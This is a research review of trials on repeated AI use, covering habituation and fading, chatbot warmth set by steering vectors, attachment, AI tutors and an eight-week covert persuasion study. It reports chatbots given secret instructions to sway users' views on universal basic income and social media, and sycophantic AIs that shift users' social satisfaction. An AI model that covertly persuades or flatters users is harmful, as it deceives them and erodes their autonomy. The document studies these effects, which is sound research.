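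Habituation can produce the same growth curve as fading. Suppose nothing fades, but each session adds only 80% as much as the one before. The total after 20 sessions is 0.49 SD, the same as in the row for r = 0.8. The two cases match after any number of sessions and differ only once people stop. If people skip the next ten sessions, the effect falls to 0.05 SD with fading but stays at 0.49 SD with habituation. A trial that ends on the last day of use would therefore not show whether the effect is temporary or permanent.

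### What data would estimate r

The smallest useful experiment has two sessions a week apart and four randomly assigned groups. The invented results below assume that e is 0.10 SD and r is 0.6, and that the researchers test everyone right after the second session.

| Group | First session | Second session | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No AI | No AI | 0 |
| Early | AI | No AI | 0.06 SD |
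| Late | No AI | AI | 0.10 SD |
| Both | AI | AI | 0.16 SD |

The late group's effect is e, and dividing the early group's effect by e gives r. The group with both sessions tests whether the two effects add together. A combined effect below 0.16 SD would suggest habituation, and one above it would suggest that the first session made people more susceptible to the second. The researchers would need to run versions with different gaps, because an r measured over a week doesn't apply to someone who uses AI every hour.

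With effects this small, though, an experiment would need roughly 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an r of 0.5 from an r of 0.95 at the usual 5% significance level. The leftover effects after one session would be 0.05 and 0.095 SD. After 20 sessions, the totals would be 0.2 and 1.28 SD, and about 14 people per group would be enough. Adding sessions can therefore be far more informative about accumulation than adding people, although this calculation assumes that e and r hold steady, and real trials also lose participants.

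A simpler step is to add a delayed test to experiments researchers are already running. Liu and colleagues could have randomly chosen half of their participants to solve the final problems the next day instead of immediately. If the gap had vanished by then, there would be much less reason to worry that the effect accumulates with repeated use.

### Why short studies are still worth running

In a 15-minute session, nearly everyone receives the intended dose, which is much harder to achieve over months. Short studies are also good for learning how an effect works. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had trained against it. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, its advantage disappeared. This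 suggests that much of the advantage comes from how much information the AI can deliver. It would be very hard to learn this by following ordinary users for a year. A finding about how an effect works may also apply to new situations better than an estimate of its size.

But the laboratory removes much of what shapes ordinary use. Participants concentrate because they are paid to, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained political conversation would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The tasks are also often new to participants, as the Python library was in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The effect of AI on learning something new may be weak evidence of its effect on skills a person has had for 20 years.

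Participants in a single session also have no chance to adapt. A student who relies on ChatGPT for homework and then fails a quiz can use it differently before the exam. In the fraction experiments, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, pay didn't depend on the answers, and the study ended three problems later. Real users may do better than these participants because they learn from such failures.

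People may also fail to notice these effects. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who'd had AI help rated their own success more highly after the unaided round than people who had never had it, although they had not reliably played better. Someone who thinks they are doing well has little reason to change how they use AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that reliance could reinforce itself, because each shortcut makes the next piece of unaided work feel harder. In that case e would grow over time, and the simple model would underestimate the harm.

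### When extrapolation is reasonable

Using one session to predict the effects of months of use is reasonable to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. A follow-up shows that some of the effect survives the usual gap between sessions.
2. Later sessions have about as much effect as the first.
3. Ordinary sessions resemble the one in the study in their task, length and incentives, and push people in the same direction.
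4. People do little between sessions that would undo the effect, such as practising alone or hearing the other side.
5. The outcome still has room to change.

The persuasion experiments meet the first condition, at least for political opinions, but mostly fail the third, because an ordinary chatbot user doesn't hear the same side of the same issue argued every day. The fraction experiments do better on the third condition, since a teenager who copies answers from ChatGPT every evening is doing something quite similar to what many participants did. But they haven't been shown to meet the first, because nobody has measured whether the effect lasts until the following evening.

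The direction of a long-run effect is easier to predict than its size. If AI use displaces practice, and people don't make up for it elsewhere, it will probably weaken the skill whatever the exact value of r. Longer-run data can support such a prediction. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined an online maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and found that students spent less time studying and learned less on the kinds of problems that AI can easily answer. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, but it covers a much longer period than a single session.

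Some extrapolations are too extreme to be plausible. If the loss of 0.2 SD in the second fraction experiment recurred in every session, and 95% of the accumulated loss carried over from each session to the next, 20 sessions would produce a loss of about 2.6 SD. After less than a month of daily homework, the average user would do worse than about 99% of people who had never used AI, and teachers would probably have noticed. A lasting loss of 0.2 or 0.4 SD would be much harder to detect without a trial.

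## What changes when people use an AI system for weeks?

Trials that last for weeks can show whether the effects of one conversation fade, add up or weaken with repetition. So far, researchers have found that people tire of some chatbots and grow to like others, and that attachment can grow even while enjoyment falls. But researchers have randomised the kind of AI people use far more often than how much they use it. The trials are therefore better evidence about which chatbots affect people than about how much use it takes to affect them.

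### What each trial counts as exposure

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 participants to nine conditions of about 109 people each. The conditions combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Participants were required to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and could continue for as long as they chose. Their total use over the 28 days averaged about 2.5 hours.

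Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, fixed how often people talked to the AI. In one trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, 20 in total. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and were due to answer a follow-up survey about a month later. In both trials, they randomised how warm the AI was, whether it had a memory, and whether people discussed emotional or political topics.

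Two trials from 2026 studied personal advice from AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed their problems with it 12 times over three weeks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and varied what information the chatbot had about each person.

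In the smallest trial, 67 people discussed news items with an AI in three sessions over four weeks (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*).

| Trial | Planned contact with AI | What the researchers randomised | Group without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | At least 140 minutes over 28 days | Text or voice, kind of conversation | No |
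| Kirk and colleagues, repeated | 20 conversations, 100 to 200 minutes | Warmth, topic, memory | No |
| Kirk and colleagues, single | 1 conversation | Warmth, topic, memory | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations, 84 to 240 turns | Agreement with the user, or no AI | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 conversations, 75 to 100 minutes | What the AI knew about the user | No |
| Rani and colleagues | 12 news items, up to 108 exchanges | Only which news items people saw | No |

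"Exposure" means different things in these trials. Kirk and colleagues use it for the number of sessions, and Ibrahim and colleagues for repeated affirmation from a sycophantic AI. A participant in the "repeated exposure" trial could have spent as little as 100 minutes with the chatbot in a month, less than someone who uses AI for two hours a day spends in one day. None of these trials randomly assigned some users to have more conversations than others.

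### Why the MIT and OpenAI trial doesn't show that longer use causes loneliness

The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported some effects of voice and topic. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of either on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

ChatGPT may still have affected people. All nine groups used it, so the comparison shows only that speaking instead of typing, or discussing personal matters instead of other topics, made no detectable difference. If a few minutes of use a day made everybody slightly lonelier, all nine groups would have changed together, and the study had no group without AI to compare them with.

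Longer daily use was associated with more loneliness at the end of the study (beta = 0.03) and more emotional dependence (beta = 0.10). A beta is the expected difference in the outcome for each one-unit difference in use, with the model's other variables held constant.

These are only associations, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The pattern appeared in all nine assigned conditions, but that repetition doesn't rule out self-selection. If lonely people chat for longer, they probably do so whether they type or speak, so the same bias would appear in every condition.

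A longer study supports this alternative. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found that people who felt less socially connected went on to increase their social use of chatbots. Evidence that chatbot use predicts later loneliness was mixed. More use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but had no significant effect on the broader measure of connection.

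Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, also tended to depend on it more. Someone who likes and trusts a chatbot may use it for longer and also become attached to it, without the longer use causing the attachment.

### How to set a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues could randomise their dose because it was a property of the model. They varied "relationship-seeking", which includes joking, claiming to have feelings or personal experiences, and showing interest in a continuing relationship with the user. To control its strength, they used a *steering vector*, which works as follows:

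1. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations.
2. The researchers collected thousands of example conversations, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply.
3. They trained another list of numbers, the steering vector, on these pairs. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes the other replies more likely.
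4. During the trial, they multiplied the vector by a chosen strength, λ, and added the result each time the model wrote a reply:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose the activations were two numbers, (3, 1), and the steering vector was (0.4, −0.2). With λ = 0.5, the new activations would be (3.2, 0.9). With λ = −1, they would be (2.6, 1.2). The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal numbers anyone can download and modify, at five strengths: −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behavior), 0.5 and 1 (warmest).

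Instructing the model to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override those instructions. The researchers simulated users who asked the AI to change its style partway through a conversation. Models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Steering should keep the delivered dose close to the assigned one. But this test used steering strengths of 1.5 and −1.5, which are outside the range used in the trials. The unsteered model was also easy to shift, so participants assigned to λ = 0 could have changed their own dose just by asking.

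In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the AI seemed rose linearly with λ. A curved response in the main results is therefore unlikely to come from unequal steps between the doses.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Too much warmth seems to put people off. The study tested only five strengths, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median model from 2025 was about as warm as a model at λ = 0.28, not far below the strength with the largest effects.

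Steering the model to be warmer also raised its score on a test of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some people may have responded to the flattery instead of the warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving their agreeable, neutral and challenging AIs the same instructions about tone and style, and varying only how the AIs responded to the user's views.

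### Does the appeal wear off?

To see whether people habituated to the AI, Kirk and colleagues had participants in the month-long trial rate how engaging it was, from 0 to 100, after each conversation. They mostly compared ratings for the two warm strengths with ratings for the two cold ones. In the first session, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold AI. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points.

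Habituation accounts for only about half of this change. As people got bored with the warm AI, their ratings of it fell by 0.17 points per session, or 3.2 points between the first session and the twentieth. They also got used to the cold AI, and their ratings of it rose by 0.19 points per session, or 3.6 points in total.

The topic had a similar effect. At first, people found emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. By contrast, people found warm and cold AIs about equally helpful all month.

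Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whereas habituation would predict a decline. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first session and the fifth. People also rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. All three groups showed this pattern, including the one whose chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next, so personalisation doesn't explain it.

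The two results could both be right if people grow closer to a chatbot over the first few sessions and then feel less close to it. Kirk and colleagues asked about feelings such as connection and understanding only once a week, starting after the fifth conversation, and the DeepMind trial would have ended by then. Ibrahim and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Over their three-week trial, people came to feel slightly more understood by both the agreeable AI and the neutral one, while other ratings, such as mood after a conversation, stayed flat or declined slightly. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

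The narrowing gap between warm and cold AI is stronger evidence than the rising scores in the DeepMind trial. Both groups in the month-long trial answered the same questions equally often, so survey fatigue should have affected them similarly. In the DeepMind trial, everyone had five sessions of the same kind, and the analysis included only people who completed all five. Scores may have risen partly because people learned to ask better questions, or because those who were losing interest dropped out.

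The DeepMind trial also shows that results from a first session can mislead. One group's chatbot had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and another's used notes from earlier sessions. After the first session, people in these groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.39 and 0.34 points respectively. The second chatbot had no notes yet, and the researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise its answers may have caused the difference. In the questionnaire group, willingness then rose faster than in the control group, by about 0.05 points per session, which would have closed roughly half of the gap by the fifth day.

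### Attachment after the novelty fades

Kirk and colleagues measured *separation distress* each Friday by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement was about six points higher with warm AI than with cold AI. It rose in every condition, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer AI.

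However, the rise came mostly from the final week. On the first three Fridays, people knew they would talk to the AI again on Monday, but on the last Friday they were about to lose it. Part of the increase could therefore be a reaction to the trial ending instead of attachment built up over the month. The ending is less likely to explain the difference between warm and cold AI, because both groups faced it. But the evidence that distress rose faster with warmer AI was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

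Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the AI and less connected to it. Kirk and colleagues interpret the combination using addiction research, which distinguishes "liking" something from "wanting" it because a person can keep pursuing something they no longer enjoy. To see how often this happened, they estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress were rising or falling.

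| | Distress rising | Distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signals of dependency in the 23.0% of people who came to like the AI less but became sadder to stop using it. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because the categories depend only on the direction of each trend, however slight. Liking fell in 41% of people and distress at stopping rose in 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68) would show both. The observed figure is lower, so liking and distress tended to move together.

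The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. The dependency pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with the warm AI than with the cold one, or one additional case for every 23 people. It was about 9 points more common among people who discussed emotional topics with the warm AI than among those who discussed political topics with the cold one, or one additional case for every 11 people. This suggests that warmth makes the pattern more common, although the tests were one-sided.

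The researchers also tested attachment without relying on a questionnaire. At the end of the trial, they told people that the AI's servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to it or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who finished immediately (65.6 points compared with 35.9). People said goodbye most often to moderately warm AI. Quite a few also said goodbye to the coldest AI, and 15.8% of them came away feeling more negative about it. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

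### Which effects needed repetition?

Several effects of warmth appeared after 20 conversations but not after one.

| Effect of warm AI compared with cold AI | After 20 conversations | After one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious (0–100) | +4.9 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |

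Warmth also affected whether people said goodbye, but only in the month-long trial. The odds of someone saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one.

Kirk and colleagues recruited both sets of participants from the same pool but did not randomly assign them to one conversation or 20. Within each trial, they randomly assigned who got the warm AI, so each column of the table is evidence of cause and effect. But the difference between the columns can't be attributed to the number of conversations, because people who agree to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may already be keener on AI than people who sign up for a single session.

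The timing of the questions about companionship and consciousness is also a problem. People in the month-long trial answered them in their final session, right after talking to the AI, while people in the other trial answered them about a month after their only conversation. One conversation may therefore have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it. In the accumulation model, the difference between the trials would then reflect how much of the effect survives between sessions, rather than the number of sessions. Testing the single-conversation group immediately would have helped to separate these two explanations. The goodbye task avoids this problem because everyone did it at the end of a session that included a conversation.

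Other effects appeared quickly and then seemed to level off, at least over a few weeks. Warm AI made people see the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points out of 100. This shift appeared by the end of the first week, with no significant change after that. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that the agreeable AI's effect on where people wanted to turn for advice emerged early and persisted for all three weeks. In their separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the agreeable AI made people expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (0.18 SD more than with the neutral AI).

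### Mental health and relationships with people

A month of using warm AI had no measurable effect on mental health compared with a month of using cold AI. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and related problems into two scores. The difference between warm and cold AI was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make even a modest average effect of warmth unlikely at this amount of use. This comparison doesn't show whether using either AI for a month was better or worse than using no AI.

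Mood during the sessions was a poor guide to these longer-term results. Right after a conversation, people felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale with warm AI than with cold AI, but this benefit shrank over the month. Talking about emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics (−0.06 SD). People who discussed politics for a month ended with better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed their feelings ended about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who have emotional conversations miss out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed. But the comparison with people who had one conversation also relies on groups that weren't randomly assigned.

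Ibrahim and colleagues found a clearer difference in how people felt about their relationships. Those who had the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had the neutral AI (a difference of 0.20 SD), but they didn't spend less time with other people. They also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family.

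The researchers' explanation is that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge each other. Consistent with this, people who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the AI, while the gap was only 0.13 points for people who used the agreeable AI. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. However, the gap itself was not randomly assigned. Someone who had a bad month with their friends might report both less satisfaction and a narrower gap, whatever the AI did.

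Social satisfaction wasn't one of the four main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. Of those four, only the preference for AI advice differed significantly between the agreeable and neutral AIs. The study found no clear effect on feeling understood by other people, on intellectual humility, or on rating oneself above the average person. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement would matter most there. Agreeable and neutral AIs may differ less in ordinary conversations.

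The trial included people without AI, but they completed only the first and last surveys, and the finding about social satisfaction compares one AI with another. It shows that an AI's agreement can affect how satisfied people are, but not that asking AI for advice leaves them less satisfied than not asking.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a more positive result from a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app. People with access to the app had more positive emotions than the control group at week 4 (by 0.23 SD) and week 6 (by 0.33 SD). The researchers suspect that the app's encouragement to do things with other people, such as expressing gratitude, contributed to its social benefits. Using Flourish is quite different from open-ended conversation with a warm chatbot, so the two trials don't conflict. Because the benefit was delayed, a trial that ended after the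 first few sessions could have missed it.

### More accurate beliefs without better judgement

An AI that corrects people's mistakes could also teach them to make fewer. To test this, Rani and colleagues showed people news headlines with images, some of them real and some made by AI. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, each participant went through three steps:

1. They judged four items as real or fake without help.
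2. They discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could use web search results and argued for the correct answer, and then judged them again.
3. They judged four new items without help.

Talking to the AI improved accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points. People who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But the researchers had checked the AI on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so following the AI was nearly always the right choice. The trial therefore couldn't test whether the people who accepted good advice would also have rejected bad advice.

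The judgements in the first step are the best test of lasting skill, because people made them two weeks after their previous conversation. By week 4, people had discussed eight news items with a fact-checking AI, but their accuracy on these judgements was 6.8 points lower than at week 0. The decline wasn't statistically significant (95% interval −15.3 to 1.7), but the interval makes a meaningful improvement in spotting fakes unlikely.

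Accuracy in the third step fell by a statistically significant 15.3 points over the four weeks. Rani and colleagues suggest that using the AI left people temporarily dependent on it or mentally tired. But there is only weak evidence that accuracy fell more after AI use than before it. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, and each has a standard error of about 4.3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.3² + 4.3²) ≈ 6.1 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.17.

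It is also unclear whether the AI caused either decline, because no comparison group did the same tasks without it. People may have become less careful by their third 40-minute session. The drop after AI use came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Carelessness alone should have lowered accuracy on both. But it could still have contributed if people were also becoming more inclined to call items real, which would have offset the loss on real items and added to the loss on fake ones. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison group without AI would help to explain the decline.

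When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards, without its help (correlation 0.29), though they tended to do slightly worse while using it. This would fit the idea that people learn more when they do the thinking themselves. However, the researchers tested many conversational strategies, and this result only just reached significance (p = 0.047), so it could easily be due to chance.

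Participants' own accounts were often more optimistic than their scores. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as becoming more confident over the month that the AI was helping them learn. One complained in the first session that the AI hadn't cited its sources, but by week 4 credited it with teaching them to cross-check articles. The groupings are doubtful, though, because the researchers use the same comments from one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism about the AI and growing dependence on it.

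## In field trials, how much of the intended exposure do people receive?

Field trials introduce an AI into people's ordinary schoolwork or daily life and leave much of the use up to them. In recent field studies, average use has ranged from about 3% to 125% of what the organisers planned. A weak result can therefore mean either that the AI had little effect or that few people encountered it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

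For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform and were paid for weekly tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. The study's topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person.

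| Group | People | Next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Chatbot that argued against their view on UBI when the topic fitted | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary chatbot | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary chatbot | Openly argued against their view on UBI |

All participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. The covert chatbot had instructions to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the topic fitted. For instance, a UBI supporter who asked about taxes might have read a passing remark about what UBI would cost.

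The covert chatbot moved people's views by 0.034 SD towards the side it argued (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07). The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant, and the overt conversation shifted them by 21 points.

### From 65 conversations to 120 words

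People in the covert group used the chatbot a lot, but very little of that use involved UBI.

| Measure | Covert group |
|---|---|
| Conversations per person | About 65 |
| Conversations per person that mentioned UBI | About 2.2 |
| People with at least one mention of UBI | 60% |
| People with at least one conversation arguing the assigned side | 44% |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words |

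Participants received about 120 words in eight weeks (2.2 conversations at 54 words per conversation). The overt chatbot typically delivered 212 words in one conversation.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for all three groups, which nearly doubled the share over the remaining three weeks. At the earlier pace, the same increase would have taken 11 more weeks. The figure of 60% therefore partly reflects the researchers' efforts to steer people towards the economy.

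Exposure also depended on which side the chatbot argued. People it tried to persuade to support UBI had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned UBI, compared with 1.8 for people it tried to persuade to oppose it. Arguments in favour were easier to bring up naturally, and arguments against often began by conceding UBI's benefits.

The dose would probably have been even smaller for most other political issues. About 1.8% of conversations on the platform were about economic problems and 4.5% were about everyday money and work, but only 0.3% were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. Having the chatbot raise its topic more often could have increased the dose, but might have driven people away. Even at the level tested, the covert group ended up 0.11 SD less willing to keep using the platform than the control group, though both groups sent about the same number of messages during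 the trial.

### Why this isn't a comparison of long and short exposure

The covert and overt groups differed in much more than duration, so comparing them doesn't show that one conversation persuades people more than eight weeks of exposure. The overt conversation was entirely about UBI, and people had to reply to its arguments. In the covert group, people read a brief remark while they were trying to do something else. The overt chatbot's aim was also obvious to people, who rated it 1.55 SD higher for "trying to persuade" them than the control group rated the chat about autumn. The same difference for the covert chatbot was only 0.13 SD.

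An earlier test on the same platform suggests that how much people attend to the topic matters more than whether the persuasion is open. During the four weeks of familiarisation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. Their views moved by 0.17 SD compared with those of people who had a balanced chatbot, so covert persuasion can evidently have a sizeable effect when the conversation is about the right subject. However, views on social media may be easier or harder to change than views on UBI.

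Timing also differed. The researchers measured the overt group's views right after the conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI a month before the survey. In the social media test, the effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after about nine. In the main trial, the covert effect was 0.099 SD among people who, in the 24 hours before the survey, had a conversation suited to raising UBI. This was about three times the overall effect. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data and warn against reading it as causal, but it is consistent with the effect of each mention fading.

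A test of duration would keep the content the same, for example by giving some people one overt conversation and others eight. The researchers in this trial came closest to that when they tested whether people with more opportunities for covert persuasion changed their minds more. They replayed each person's pre-trial conversations to predict how often the chatbot would bring up UBI. The third with the highest predictions went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the effect on their views was no larger.

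This is weak evidence against a dose-response relationship. The covert group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, so if every conversation had the same effect, each would have moved views by 0.034 / 1.2 ≈ 0.028 SD. The extra 1.09 conversations in the top third would then have added only about 0.03 SD. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 SD apart, so the effect would rise by about 0.014 SD for each SD of predicted exposure. The trial's estimate was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.038. That interval includes both 0.014 and zero, so the result is consistent with either a straight-line relationship or none.

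### The effect on people who were exposed

Because 40% of the covert group never saw UBI mentioned, the intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD averages in many people whom the persuasion never reached. The *complier effect* is the average effect on people who received the exposure because of their assignment. If 60% of a group are compliers and the assignment does nothing to the other 40%, the effect on the whole group is 0.60 times the effect on the compliers. Rearranging gives:

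complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference in exposure between the groups

If the control group's exposure was zero, this is 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD.

Velez and colleagues report a slightly higher figure, 0.068 SD, because they counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, and dividing the covert effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.067. Both their figure and the lower one are less than a fifth of the overt effect of 0.36 SD. So low exposure made the covert effect smaller, but it accounts for little of the gap between the covert and overt effects.

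The calculation needs four assumptions:

1. Chance alone decides who is in which group.
2. Assignment affects the outcome only through the exposure that the researchers count. Statisticians call this the *exclusion restriction*.
3. Nobody does the opposite of their assignment, in the sense of receiving the exposure only if assigned to the control group. This is called *monotonicity*.
4. One person's assignment doesn't affect another person's outcome.

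Randomisation ensured that the first assumption held. The third is very plausible here, since fewer than 1% of people in the other two groups had a conversation that argued the relevant side. The second is more doubtful. A remark that mentioned UBI without clearly taking the assigned side may still have changed some people's views, but the figure of 0.068 SD is calculated as if the whole effect came from people who read a clear argument.

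A stricter definition of exposure always produces a larger complier effect from the same data. Suppose 20% of the covert group had at least three persuasive conversations and nobody in the control group did. Counting only those people as exposed would give 0.034 / 0.20 = 0.17 SD. This estimate would be correct only if one or two conversations had no effect.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result applies only to the compliers. In this trial, they were people whose ordinary conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI. Someone who only asks about recipes might respond quite differently to an argument about UBI.

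### How much students use AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors show how much the dose students receive depends on who starts the conversation. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone, half of them randomly assigned to use Google's Gemini. Teachers planned the lessons and had students work in pairs with Gemini. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in which some grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools used the practice website Khan Academy during daily remedial maths sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available throughout, but talking to it was mostly up to the student. LA School Report describes a third programme, which Stanford researchers studied in two school districts.

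| Study | Planned use | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 12 hours of lessons over 8 weeks | About 15 hours |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day | 30 minutes of practice and 1.7 chats with the tutor a week |
| Stanford study, in LA School Report | Two 30-minute sessions a week | About 2 minutes a week in one district, 5 in the other |

The eight-week trial in Sierra Leone delivered nearly as many hours as the Tennessee programme did in two school years. Students in the Tennessee programme averaged 5.7 hours of practice in the first year and 10.8 in the second.

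The hours in Sierra Leone come from attendance records, so they include the teacher's introduction and the class discussion in each lesson as well as the time students spent reading or typing. Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, or about 130 for each of the 871 students in the Gemini classes. If each pair and Gemini alternated messages, the pair typed roughly nine an hour.

In Tennessee, schools shortened or cancelled many sessions for tests, trips and staff absences. The average of 30 minutes also includes students who had already left the remedial programme. Those still in it practised for 38 minutes a week. Students used the AI tutor, Khanmigo, much less. In the second year, 96% of students in the usage records sent it at least one message, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

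Most of the students' messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. At 1.7 chats a week and about four student messages per chat, that is roughly one such message per student per week. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically soon after the page loaded, but there was no detectable increase in how often students messaged it.

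Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the control group at the end of the trial (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49). The estimated effect was a gain of about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and a small loss in grade 7. In Tennessee, being in a grade that used the programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low attribute this mainly to the practice exercises, because the gain per hour was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Students in most of the control sessions also used maths software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI tutor.

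*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the fraction experiments) reports a trial at a large American university with 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, those with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with access, a difference that was only marginally significant. Students with access also participated less in the course's online learning system, by 0.90 SD.

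This result is also an intention-to-treat effect, but dividing it by the share of students who used the tutor could be misleading. If half of them used it, the division would give a loss of 0.74 SD for users, on the assumption that nobody else was harmed. But if online participation collapses, a student who never opens the tutor may still find nobody answering questions on the discussion board. Access would then affect grades through something other than the student's own use, which violates the exclusion restriction.

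"Access to an AI tutor" can also mean different things. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit from tools that instructors designed for their own classes, including a practice tutor that withheld final answers and a coding partner that explained errors without writing the graded code.

### One trial, several effects

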